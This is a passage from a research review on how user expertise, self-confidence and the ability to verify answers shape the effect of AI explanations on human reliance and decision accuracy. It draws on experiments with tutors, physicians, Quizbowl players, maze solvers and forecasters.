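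The tutors followed the AI less than the non-tutors did, but the reasons changed the tutors' behavior more. Looking only at the condition with reasons would not reveal this larger effect.

Highlights, by contrast, barely changed tutors' agreement with GPT-4 but raised non-tutors' agreement by about 4 points, whether GPT-4 was right or wrong. A researcher who had tested only highlights might have concluded that explanations affect only novices.

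I would not lean hard on these differences.

Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the reasons affected the two groups differently, and with fewer than 50 people in each group, gaps of 3 to 5 points could easily be due to chance. The non-tutors also had less room to increase how often they followed the verdicts, because they already followed most of them.

The tutors' expertise is also in some doubt. Working alone, they judged 69.6% of the responses correctly, compared with 71.4% for the non-tutors. They had professional training, but their average age was only 22, and the training module had just taught both groups what good praise looks like. The tutors may therefore have been reluctant to follow GPT-4 more because they saw themselves as tutors than because they knew more.

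Neither reasons nor highlights significantly improved accuracy. Tutors spent about 6 seconds on each response when they saw only a verdict and more than 10 when they also saw an explanation, so they seem to have looked at the explanations.

### How much professionals' decisions improve

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) studied 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have had much less training in it. Each physician saw eight X-rays, each with written findings and a proposed diagnosis. On four of them, arrows pointed to the part of the image that had determined the diagnosis. Some physicians read that the advice came from an AI model and others that it came from a radiologist, but a senior radiologist had prepared all of it.

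With the arrows, the non-radiologists' accuracy rose by 5.66 points (p = 0.042) and the radiologists' by 3.41 points (p = 0.120). Only the non-radiologists' gain was statistically significant.

But this isn't good evidence that the radiologists gained less. Calculated from the p-values, the standard errors of the two gains are roughly 2.8 and 2.2 points. The gains differ by 2.25 points, with a standard error of about 3.5, so a gap this large would be unremarkable even if the arrows helped both groups equally. The 2019 result about newcomers has the same weakness.

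The radiologists also had little room to improve, as Gaube and colleagues note. When they had arrows and believed the advice came from an AI, they were right in 94.6% of cases, compared with 86.8% for the other physicians. On the hardest X-ray, which many people got wrong, the arrows seemed to help radiologists a good deal. Gaube and colleagues also suggest that radiologists may already know where to look from the written findings.

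Accuracy in this experiment meant only agreement with correct advice, because the advice was always correct and physicians answered by agreeing or disagreeing with it. The arrows increased that agreement, but they might have increased acceptance of wrong advice just as much. Gaube and colleagues suspect that their participants would have accepted wrong advice, because physicians in an earlier experiment with the same cases often did.

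*Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* describes a small trial in which lung cancer specialists and other doctors improved by similar amounts. Ten specialists and ten non-specialists each judged ten real cases, first unaided and then with a model's predictions and explanations. One task was to predict whether treatment would control the disease. The specialists' sensitivity, the share of "yes" cases that they identified, rose from 68% to 83%, while the non-specialists' rose from 77% to 90%. But the doctors saw the predictions and explanations together, on their second look at each case, so some of the gain may not be due to the explanations.

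A trivia game gives a more detailed picture of what experts do with different kinds of explanation. In Quizbowl, players hear or read a question that starts with obscure clues and ends with easy ones, and they can interrupt at any point to answer. A correct answer earns ten points and a wrong one costs five. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *What can AI do for me?*, gave each player a computer teammate with three displays, which they switched on and off at random from question to question:

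- a list of the computer's top guesses, with a score for each
- highlights on the words in the question that pointed to its top guess
- evidence, in the form of passages from Wikipedia or earlier questions that had led it to the guess

Feng and Boyd-Graber analysed 1,983 answers from 30 experts, who were Quizbowl enthusiasts, and 600 answers from 30 novices recruited on Mechanical Turk. The AI's displays had less overall effect on the experts' accuracy than on the novices'. The most useful single display was highlights for experts and evidence for novices. When highlights and evidence appeared together, the experts gained more than the two displays gave them separately, but the novices did not. Feng and Boyd-Graber suggest that the combination overloaded the novices, and that practised players know when they can safely look away from the question.

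The novices also became reckless. With the displays they answered at about the same point as the experts, though they were right less often, whereas without the displays they answered much later than the experts. The experts did not become significantly more aggressive, and they were better at ignoring bad suggestions.

Experts sometimes rejected the computer's guess even when it was right. On one question, the computer correctly guessed Copernicus, but three experts gave other answers. The evidence included a statement that the preface to Copernicus's book "was not actually by him", and Feng and Boyd-Graber think the stray "not" may have confused the experts. On another question, though, three experts with the evidence had the answer before the halfway point, while the quickest expert without it needed 72% of the question.

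The comparison between experts and novices has two limitations. The experts played live against other people while the novices played alone, so competition may account for some of the difference. Also, when all the displays were off, players got no help from the computer, not even its guess, so the experiment measures the benefit of several kinds of computer help, not just explanations.

### Knowing enough to use the explanation

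Researchers can also give similar participants different tasks. In *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021), 782 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and 561 predicted whether a patch of forest was mainly spruce or fir. In a pilot, 83% of people said they knew more about reoffending than about forest cover. Participants made 32 predictions each and could revise each one after seeing a model's prediction, which came with one of four kinds of explanation or none.

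Wang and Yin tested whether explanations helped people understand the model, notice when it was uncertain, and rely on it only when it was right. On the forest task, many of the explanations did not help with any of these. On the reoffending task, the most successful kind showed how much each fact about the defendant had contributed to the prediction. Even on that task, counterfactual explanations did not seem to help people judge when to rely on the model.

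*Are Explanations Helpful?* reports more benefit from explanations where people thought they knew the subject, which is nearly the reverse of the 2019 result. A plausible reason is that people need some knowledge to interpret an explanation. If a bar chart shows that a forest's altitude counted in favour of spruce, someone who doesn't know where spruce grows can't tell whether that is sensible.

However, these participants were not criminologists. The experiment compares a subject that people have opinions about with one that most of them have never considered, and it varies reported familiarity, not measured expertise. The two tasks may also differ in other ways, such as how predictable the outcomes are.

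Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, tested a much sharper contrast in knowledge. They showed 96 English speakers a program's readings of handwritten numerals, some in the familiar 1, 2, 3 and some in Kannada, a script from southern India. Each reading came with three similar examples from the program's training data. Participants took longer over the Kannada numerals and had more trouble telling correct readings from mistakes. This shows that a similar past case isn't self-explanatory. People have to know which differences matter to use one, and a person who can't read Kannada doesn't know whether an extra loop makes a different numeral. Because everyone saw examples with both scripts, the study doesn't show how much the examples helped.

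Ford and Keane report that, in a study by Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf, explanations raised experts' trust in a decision-support system but not non-experts' trust.

An explanation's effect therefore need not steadily rise or fall as the user's knowledge increases. A complete beginner may be unable to use an explanation, a student may learn a lot from it, and a specialist may already know what it contains. None of these experiments covers that whole range with one task and one kind of explanation. "Novice" means a trained accounting student in one experiment and an English speaker looking at Kannada in another, so results that seem to conflict may come from people with different levels of knowledge.

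### People who know how the model works

A person can also be an expert in machine learning without being an expert in the subject of the predictions. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched and interviewed 23 data scientists (12 experts and 11 novices) as they explored data about Titanic passengers and a model that predicted who had survived. The participants had charts from SHAP, a widely used method for calculating how much each feature contributes to a prediction.

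Naqvi and colleagues had difficulty sorting people by expertise. They tried a self-rating scale but dropped it because nearly everyone gave themselves a high rating. A test of AI knowledge worked little better in the first round of recruitment. Interviews revealed that most high scorers knew less than their scores implied and were using generative AI during the study. The researchers then recruited through more trusted channels and used both the test and an interview.

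The novices built their understanding of the data around the SHAP charts, studying each one closely and going back to it before answering questions. The experts arrived with hypotheses and used SHAP to check some of them, often by looking at one chart of a given type and skimming the rest. Several preferred to write their own code. On ten questions about the data and the model, the novices averaged 80.9% and the experts 74.2%. The difference could easily be chance, since there were few participants and their scores varied widely, but there is no sign that the experts did better by reading selectively.

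Some of the experts' scepticism was well informed. They asked how SHAP calculated its values, and one pointed out that slight changes could alter an explanation entirely if the model had overfitted the data. But several experts mistakenly blamed SHAP for oddities in the charts that came from the data or the model and that SHAP had helped to reveal. Only two experts correctly distinguished problems with SHAP from problems with the data or the model. So experts sometimes discount an explanation for bad reasons, and its small effect on them doesn't prove that they had nothing to learn from it.

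Novices also preferred simple bar charts, but experts found these too simple and possibly biased. Experts preferred dense displays such as tables of counterfactuals, which novices called cluttered or confusing.

In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in ratings. Ten novices and ten experts in machine learning tried three kinds of explanation in a no-code program for building models. The novices rated the explanations somewhat higher, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.082), and the experts were more critical of the explanations' completeness and detail. The participants didn't make decisions with a model's advice, so the ratings don't measure adherence.

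### Why the kind and timing of an explanation matter

The most consistent finding is that AI systems as a whole influence professionals less than they influence people with less expertise. Loan analysts moved less than students towards FINALYZER's conclusions, and tutors moved less than non-tutors towards a GPT-4 verdict given without an explanation. Experts also tend to rate explanations and systems as less useful. The evidence that explanations themselves have less effect on experts is much weaker. The difference between the radiologists and the other physicians is too uncertain to support this claim, and the insolvency partners, and perhaps the tutors, responded more to explanations than their less expert counterparts did.

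Experts seem to get more from some kinds of explanation than from others. Nah and Benbasat draw on John Anderson's psychological theory, which distinguishes knowing facts from knowing how to do something. An accounting student knows what a liquidity ratio is but has to work out consciously what to do with it. With practice, this becomes a procedure that eventually takes little conscious thought. Under this theory, definitions and general facts should help the student much more than they help an experienced analyst. Nah and Benbasat cite an experiment that fits this prediction. In Mao and Benbasat (2001), novices asked for more explanations of this kind than experts did, and the system's knowledge influenced the novices more.

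The theory also led to a prediction that experts would seldom accept a system's advice, because their own problem-solving had become automatic. The insolvency experiment gives this prediction less support. Arnold and colleagues found that novices used more definitions and more explanations of how to begin on a problem, as the theory would suggest. But experts used explanations too, and they used more than novices did of those about procedure and those that came after the recommendation.

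A loan officer with twenty years' experience already knows how the facts about an applicant relate, so a feedforward explanation won't change her decision. But she can't tell from experience how the system reached its conclusion about a particular applicant. If it recommends refusing someone she would have approved, a feedback explanation could show that it gave great weight to a missed payment she had overlooked, or that it treated a change of job as a sign of trouble. She might change her mind in the first case and override the system in the second. A trainee needs the feedforward explanation first, because without it he has no view of his own to compare with the recommendation.

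The timing of an explanation matters because people tend to ask for one when a recommendation looks wrong to them. They can notice this only after seeing the recommendation, and usually only if they have some idea of what it should have been. An experienced officer is therefore likely to want explanations at different moments from a beginner, and for different cases. If researchers give her only general explanations in advance, they may well find that explanations have no effect on experts. They might find the opposite, with the same officer and system, if they explained the recommendations she disagrees with.

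The Dining Guru's bar chart was also a feedback explanation, but it had no detectable effect on adherence among players who claimed to know such games. This is compatible with the result for the insolvency partners, because the partners actually knew the work, while the players had only said they knew the games.

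## When users can check the answer without the explanation

A loan officer who has already worked out the right decision can check an AI's recommendation without an explanation. This is the simplest reason why explanations might have less effect on people who know the task, and it applies even if they aren't stubborn or overconfident. If it is correct, explanations should help most when users can check a recommendation with the explanation but not without it.

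### Checking with and without an explanation

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the recommendation. In their main example, an AI reports that there is a way through a maze. A person then has to either trust it or solve the maze. But if the AI also draws its route, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions are quick to check but, as far as anyone knows, can take extremely long to find.

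Small changes to the task can remove this benefit. To check which of three exits is nearest, a person needs the shortest route to each, not just a route to one. The same type of explanation can also be enough to check one answer but not another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to confirm where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise for a film's special effects doesn't confirm that a review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

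Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier experiments. They looked for complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. In 21 of the results, the explanations neither allowed checking nor led to complementary performance, and in five they did both. In the other three, people achieved complementary performance with or without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed checking, and they already knew the results. Also, one of the five successes is the Quizbowl experiment, in which players with the displays off didn't see the computer's guess either.

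People need some basic knowledge to use even a drawn route, such as knowing that a path can't cross a wall. But if they know enough, they can check the answer without the explanation.

Another example from Fok and Weld shows why even a perfectly checkable explanation adds less for an expert. Two people sort images into 1,000 categories. Avery is right 80% of the time alone, Blake is right 50% of the time, and the AI is right only 10% of the time. The explanations let both people see whether the AI is right, so they accept its correct answers and otherwise decide for themselves. Avery's accuracy rises to 82% and Blake's to 55%. In general, if the user is right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, then

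accuracy with checkable advice = *a* + (1 − *a*)*h*

gain over deciding alone = *a*(1 − *h*)

The gain is proportional to the user's own error rate. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, a user who is right 55% of the time on their own would gain 36 percentage points, while an expert who is right 90% of the time would gain 8. The expert would gain even less if the AI tended to fail on the same unusual cases they do, and more if it did well on those cases.

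Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove more generally that an ideal decision-maker gains nothing from an explanation. Because a program computes the explanation from the facts of the case and the prediction, the explanation adds no information about the outcome. Real people don't draw every correct inference from a file, so an explanation can still help them notice something they missed. Guo and colleagues therefore propose measuring how much of the achievable gain people already get from their own judgement. An explanation can add little for an officer who reads files very well. But experience doesn't guarantee that she does, so her decisions have to be compared with the best possible ones to find out.

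### What reading an explanation costs

Explanations also take time and effort to read. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that people weigh this effort against the benefit of being right, and accept the AI's answer when checking isn't worth it. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. The AI was normally right 80% of the time.

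The first study compared small, medium and large mazes. Showing the AI's route made no detectable difference to over-reliance in the small and medium mazes but reduced it in the large ones. The researchers had kept only those small mazes that all six people in a trial run could solve alone, so a drawn route probably saved little effort in them.

The other studies varied the effort of checking the AI's answer and the reward for a correct one. When the AI described its route in words ("left, up, right"), people over-relied on it about as much as when it gave no explanation. When the drawn route turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it followed the wrong advice. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance. In the last study, people were willing to give up more pay for a drawn route when the maze was harder.

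These studies used mazes, which require no special knowledge, so they compare tasks rather than people. But difficulty also depends on the person, and a routine mortgage application may be as easy for an experienced loan officer as a small maze is for anyone. If so, she might ignore explanations of routine applications and use them for difficult ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues didn't test this. Their explanations also made errors unusually easy to see, because every wrong answer came with a route that went through a wall, while a bar chart about a loan applicant has no such obvious sign of error.

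The time spent reading explanations can differ between people. Suppose an explanation takes 20 seconds to read, and a novice and an expert each decide 100 loan cases.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without explanations | 55 | 90 |
| Correct with explanations | 70 | 91 |
| Extra correct decisions | 15 | 1 |
| Total reading time | 2,000 seconds | 2,000 seconds |
| Reading time per extra correct decision | 133 seconds | 2,000 seconds |

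The expert spends 15 times as long as the novice for each extra correct decision, so she has much less reason to read the explanations. But 2,000 seconds is only about 33 minutes, which would cost the bank about $33 if her time costs $60 an hour. That is far less than a $6,000 loss on a default, so the bank might want her to read every explanation even if she would rather finish her files.

She could also open explanations only for the ten cases she was least sure about. If the case she would otherwise get wrong was among them, she would get one more decision right by spending 200 seconds on explanations. An expert who rarely opens explanations may therefore still get most of the benefit.

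An explanation can also save time by discouraging people from checking. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 members of the public to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the whole article, another saw three relevant passages, and the third saw a language model's explanation of the answer. Correct judgements took an average of 45.8 seconds with the article, 33.0 with the passages and 25.4 with the explanation. The reported accuracy and acceptance rates imply that people caught about 74% of the wrong answers with the article and 81% with the passages, but only about 41% with the explanation.

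The passages made checking quicker, whereas people seem to have partly relied on the explanations instead of checking. But they had some reason to trust the explanations, because the researchers had told them in the instructions that a different AI would check each answer. The researchers had actually prompted that AI to justify the answer. Irons and colleagues suggest that professional data curators might be less likely to accept such explanations, but they didn't test any curators.

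### Problems that people can and can't solve

The most direct evidence on whether explanations help less when people know the answer comes from *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, by Vardhan Palod, Upasana Biswas and Subbarao Kambhampati. They recruited high school graduates online and gave each one eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each problem came with an answer from the language model DeepSeek R1, and half of these answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

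Each of the five conditions had 25 people. The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering, and the third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth saw another model's argument, written afterwards, that the answer was correct. The fifth saw arguments both for and against the answer.

Before seeing the AI's answer, people reported whether they knew the answer immediately, might be able to solve the problem with more time, or couldn't solve it. The table shows how often they then judged the AI's answer correctly.

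| Shown with the answer | Knew it | Might solve it | Couldn't solve it | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% | 60.4% |

The verification argument predicts this pattern. When people said they knew the answer, they did best without an explanation. When they couldn't solve the problem, they did slightly worse than chance without one and somewhat better with any of the four kinds of explanation. Reported familiarity also seems to have reflected real knowledge here, unlike in the 2019 game.

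But the percentages in the first column are based on few judgements. Each condition had only about 200, divided among three levels of familiarity. The 61.5% for arguments on both sides could be 8 correct judgements of 13, or 16 of 26. If it was 16 of 26, and the 80.0% was 28 of 35, the difference of 18.5 points would have a standard error of about 12 points. The explanations may therefore have done no harm to people who knew the answer. The gains for people who couldn't solve the problem are probably based on more judgements, but they are also uncertain.

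The procedure also differed with familiarity. People who said they knew the answer had to give their own before seeing the AI's, while the others saw the AI's answer immediately. Committing to an answer may itself have made the first group less open to an explanation.

Palod and colleagues also measured false trust, which they define as the share of answers people judged to be right that were actually wrong. In their figures, false trust was lower when people saw reasoning traces or arguments for the answer than when they saw the answer alone, although they report that both increased it.

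| Shown with the answer | False trust | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 41.9% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 43.6% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for | 43.9% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 40.9% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

False trust was highest when people saw no explanation. Palod and colleagues attribute this to people's limited knowledge of the subjects, but that doesn't make the explanations worse than none. Their concern applies better to the last column, where the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points. It was also the explanation people most often called helpful.

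People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments for and against, which makes these explanations promising for people who can't check an answer alone. Palod and colleagues call them the only explanations that led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but summaries did this too, by a smaller margin. Reasoning traces led to the same overall accuracy as arguments for and against.

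Arguments for and against the AI's answer might also create needless doubt for someone who knows the answer. In a sample problem where the AI had correctly solved an integral, the argument against its answer mostly listed mistakes people could make in such a calculation, without pointing to one in the answer. Such doubt could explain the low 61.5%, if that result isn't due to chance.

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with easier mathematics problems. Nineteen undergraduates who had passed a placement test judged whether a language model's answers were right. They were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw a justification. Each figure covers about 150 judgements, so the small drop could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign the justifications helped.

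Zhu and colleagues gave the same problems to three small language models. Without time to reason, the models judged 55.0% of the answers correctly, and justifications raised this to 84.8%. When they could reason first, they scored 85.0% without justifications and 90.8% with them. Justifications therefore helped more when the models were weaker judges, but the 30-point gain is larger than it would be on ordinary problems. The low starting score was largely a result of how the researchers chose the problems, which they selected so that a model's quick verdict would be wrong about half the time.

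### Guidance that hinders advanced learners

Research on teaching suggests that explanations might even make experts perform worse. In the expertise reversal effect, a teaching method that helps beginners becomes useless or harmful as learners gain knowledge. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) traces this research to the mid-1990s.

Researchers often study the effect with worked examples, which show students each step of a solution. Beginners have limited working memory, and an example lets them learn the method without also having to search for a solution. More advanced students already have organised knowledge of the method. According to *Exploring the Design and Impact of Interactive Worked Examples* (2026), detailed guidance makes them process information they already know, which wastes mental effort and can reduce performance.

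Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* describes a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues, which combined 176 results from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Compared with similar students who got little support, students with little prior knowledge learned more when teaching included a lot of support, by 0.505 standard deviations, while those with a lot of prior knowledge learned less, by 0.428. If scores follow a normal curve, the average beginner with strong support would do better than about 69% of beginners with little support, and the average advanced student with strong support would do worse than about two-thirds of advanced students with little.

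Not every experiment finds a full reversal. *Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments* (2024) describes a coordinate geometry experiment in which worked examples helped weaker students more than practice did but made no significant difference to stronger students.

The idea that people spend effort on information they already have should apply to decisions as well as learning, but the effect probably isn't the same size. Researchers who study teaching measure what students can do later without help, and an advanced student who has to study a worked example loses time they could have spent practicing. A loan officer has the explanation in front of her when she decides, and can usually skip it. A worked example also teaches a correct method, whereas an AI's explanation may defend a wrong answer. And the "experts" in teaching research may just be students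 who know more than their classmates.

Checking the answer directly has less of an advantage over reading an explanation for trainees, who learn the job while making decisions. In interviews for *From Tool to Agent* (2026), less experienced workers needed fuller explanations to teach them how to reason through a case, while experts wanted help verifying their own judgement.

There is only weak evidence that explanations make experienced people's decisions worse. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) reports that people working with an AI agent averaged 125.0 points without explanations and 114.2 with them. With only 38 participants, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.087). The paper relates this to an earlier finding by Paleja and colleagues that explanations can reduce experts' performance. But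 people given explanations didn't report significantly more cognitive load, so the result doesn't support the idea from teaching research that unneeded guidance overloads learners.

Explanations could also do harm by drawing attention away from the evidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking showed that participants looked more at the explanations and less at the shift plan they were deciding about. The explanations didn't significantly change how much advice they accepted. An expert who can check a plan directly may be better off looking at it than at an explanation.

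### When the system has used a bad cue

An expert who can judge a case alone can still use an explanation to find out that the system relied on something irrelevant. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung. A radiologist would immediately see that something was wrong, while a layperson might not, so the explanation is more useful to the radiologist.

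Fok and Weld accept that explanations can reveal such errors, but they think this rarely improves decisions. An AI can make a wrong recommendation for a plausible reason, so there is no bad cue to notice. It can also make a right recommendation for a bad reason. Suppose ten recommendations rely on visibly bad cues and six of them are right anyway. If each case has only two options, an expert who rejected all ten would correct four errors and introduce six. To avoid those new errors, she would have to judge the ten cases herself, so the explanations would save her no time.

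This is less of a problem for experts than for novices, because experts can judge the cases themselves and may already have done so. A bad cue then matters most when the expert and the system disagree, as when an officer sees that the system has treated a change of job as a sign of trouble. She can override the recommendation and also report the error, which may improve later recommendations. An experiment that measures only the accuracy of her decisions would miss that benefit.

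Guo and colleagues' proof doesn't rule out this use of explanations, because it assumes an ideal decision-maker who already knows how every combination of facts and predictions relates to the outcome, including where the model tends to be wrong. A loan officer may know a lot about borrowers without knowing any of this. She may also have information that the model lacks, such as news that the applicant's employer is about to close, and an explanation could show her that the model hasn't taken it into account.

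The value of noticing a bad cue also depends on whether the user can check the answer with certainty. Someone who has solved a mathematics problem knows whether the AI's answer is right, so the AI's reasoning doesn't affect the decision. A loan officer can't verify whether an applicant will default, so she has to decide how much weight to give her own uncertain prediction and the system's. If an explanation shows that the system relied on a bad cue, she has a reason to give its prediction less weight. Experiments with mazes and exam problems may therefore underestimate how much experts can gain from explanations of predictions they can't verify.

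## When users believe they can do better than the system

A loan officer who expects to judge applicants better than the system has a reason to ignore its recommendations, and perhaps its explanations too. Unlike an officer who already knows the answer, she may be wrong to expect this. Psychologists have studied how self-confidence affects people's use of advice, but mostly with advice given without reasons, often by other people. Their experiments are therefore weaker evidence of how self-confidence affects the use of explanations.

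### How much weight people give to advice

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked students when various historical events took place, showed them another student's estimates, and let them revise their own. Suppose a student thinks the Suez Canal opened in 1905, sees an estimate of 1830 and settles on 1890. The weight of the advice is the share of the distance that the student moved:

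weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial) = (1890 − 1905) / (1830 − 1905) = 0.20

A weight of 0 means the student ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the student adopted it completely. A weight of 0.5 is a plain average, which usually works well when two people are about equally accurate, because their errors partly cancel. The canal opened in 1869, so averaging would have left the student less than two years off instead of 21.

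In Yaniv's first experiment, 30 students answered 15 questions and earned a bonus for accurate final answers. Their advisers were about as accurate as they were, but the students gave the advice an average weight of only 0.27. The half whose first answers were more accurate gave it 0.20, and the other half gave it 0.33.

The more accurate half had reason to give advice less weight, but they gave it too little. Their first answers were off by 46 years on average, only slightly better than the advisers' 50. The less accurate half were off by 66 years, so they should have given the advice more than half the weight.

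This discounting made their estimates only slightly less accurate. Yaniv calculated that if everyone had given the advice 0.17 more weight, the average error would have fallen from 38.9 to 37.8 years in the more accurate half and from 50.7 to 48.1 years in the other. Most of the benefit came from considering a second opinion at all. Similarly, a user who never opens a system's advice may lose much more accuracy than one who reads it and discounts it.

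In a second experiment with 48 students, the more accurate half gave advice a weight of 0.33 when it was close to their own estimate but only 0.17 when it was far from it. The less accurate half showed no such decline. The more knowledgeable students resisted advice most when it disagreed with them most, which is also when a system's advice could change a decision.

Yaniv measured knowledge but not self-confidence. In *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, See, Morrison and colleagues (2011) measured both. They asked 63 students to estimate the tuition fees of seven universities and rate their confidence in their answers. The students then saw estimates supposedly made by a fellow student, which were actually the correct fees rounded to the nearest hundred dollars. More confident students gave this nearly perfect advice less weight (a correlation of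 −0.45). But confidence had almost no relation to the accuracy of their first answers (its correlation with the size of their errors was −0.11, which was not significant).

See and colleagues also surveyed 208 professionals and asked co-workers how readily each one took advice, and here the relationship was much weaker. Self-confidence had a correlation of only −0.06 with the co-workers' ratings, though the relationship became stronger and statistically significant once the researchers controlled for other factors, such as whether co-workers considered the person a good leader.

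People may also discount advice more when a task feels easy. In two 2007 studies by Francesca Gino and Don Moore, according to a summary reproduced on the blog Bakadesuyo, people gave advice too little weight on easy tasks and too much on hard ones. Harvard concluded in 2023 that Gino had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. The 2007 paper has a page, *Effects Of Task Difficulty On Use Of Advice*, on Many Co-Authors, a project in which her co-authors record who collected the data for their joint work. Being listed there is not evidence against the paper, but the case for a link between confidence and discounting advice shouldn't depend on these studies.

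### Professional forecasters and an algorithm's advice

People sometimes discount a computer's advice less than a person's. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) had 202 people guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 when told it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when told it came from other people.

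In this experiment, neither people's confidence in their first guess nor how difficult they found the task predicted how much weight they gave the advice. Each person made only one guess, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest relationship. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the strong correlation that See and colleagues found among 63 students as typical.

Logg and colleagues then compared 301 members of the public with 70 US national security professionals. Everyone guessed the weight of the man in the photograph and made three forecasts: whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of that year, and whether Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union by July 2017. The advice on the forecasts was the average from a forecasting tournament, and the researchers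 attributed this advice either to forecasters or to an algorithm.

The professionals took about 0.6 standard deviations less advice than the public. The public gave advice more weight when it supposedly came from an algorithm than when it supposedly came from people, while the professionals heavily discounted both. The two groups forecast about equally well with advice supposedly from people, but the professionals were less accurate than the public when it supposedly came from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues attribute this to the professionals' discounting of the advice.

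But the loss of accuracy was measured on only three events, and the advice was bad on one of them. It gave the sanctions a 12% chance, and they came two days before the deadline, so anyone who ignored that forecast in favour of a higher one did better. With three different events, discounting the advice could have reduced the professionals' accuracy much more, or not at all.

It is also unclear how much of the discounting came from self-confidence. The professionals made forecasts at work more often than the public did, but may not have been surer of their answers. The groups differed in other ways too. Only three of the 70 professionals were women, compared with about half of the public, and See and colleagues found that women took more advice than men.

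Even members of the public gave algorithms less weight than they should have. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told some people that an algorithm's estimate drew on 314 people's guesses. If a person's own guess is no better than the others, it should get a weight of about 0.003 (1/315). On average, people gave their own guess a weight of 0.66 and the algorithm's estimate 0.34. Yaniv (2012) describes the same problem with human advisers: people give advisers' opinions about the same total weight whether there are two advisers or eight.

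### What an explanation can do for a self-confident user

Yaniv thinks people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. People who know more about a subject can recall more reasons, so they give advice less weight. This fits the evidence described in *Context of advice* that people combine estimates well when none of them is their own.

If Yaniv is right, explanations should reduce discounting, because they give users the reasons they lack for the advice. Knowledgeable users might benefit most, since they discount advice most, which is the opposite of the 2019 claim. But if users discount advice because they think their own judgement is better, they could find the reasons sensible and still prefer their own answer.

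A simple calculation shows how self-confidence could limit an explanation's effect even on a user who reads and believes it. Suppose a loan officer estimates the value of a house, and the system then gives its own estimate. If neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent, the best weight for the system's estimate is

*s*² / (*s*² + *v*²)

where *s* is the officer's typical error and *v* is the system's. The officer has to use what she believes these errors to be. Suppose an explanation convinces her that the system's typical error is $15,000 instead of $20,000.

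| What the officer believes her own typical error to be | Weight before the explanation | Weight after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| $10,000 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| $20,000 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| $40,000 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.08 |

The explanation changes every officer's opinion of the system by the same amount, but it hardly affects the decisions of the most self-confident officer. If her typical error is really $40,000, she loses a lot of accuracy by relying on her own judgment, but the explanation gives her no information about how accurate she is. Feedback on how her past valuations turned out would address her mistaken belief about her accuracy more directly.

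Explanations also have less effect on the least self-confident officer, because she already follows the system closely. They therefore have the most effect on users who think they and the system are about equally good.

In the experiments by Yaniv, by See and colleagues, and by Logg and colleagues, people received advice without reasons, so the results can't show whether real users behave like these officers.

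### Trust minus self-confidence

With many systems, users have to choose between doing a task themselves and leaving it to the machine, and can't blend their own estimate with the machine's. In 1994, John Lee and Neville Moray proposed that people make this choice by comparing their trust in the machine with their confidence in themselves. Pak, McLaughlin and Baldwin (2016) summarise the finding in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, writing that users often forgo automation when their self-confidence exceeds their trust in it.

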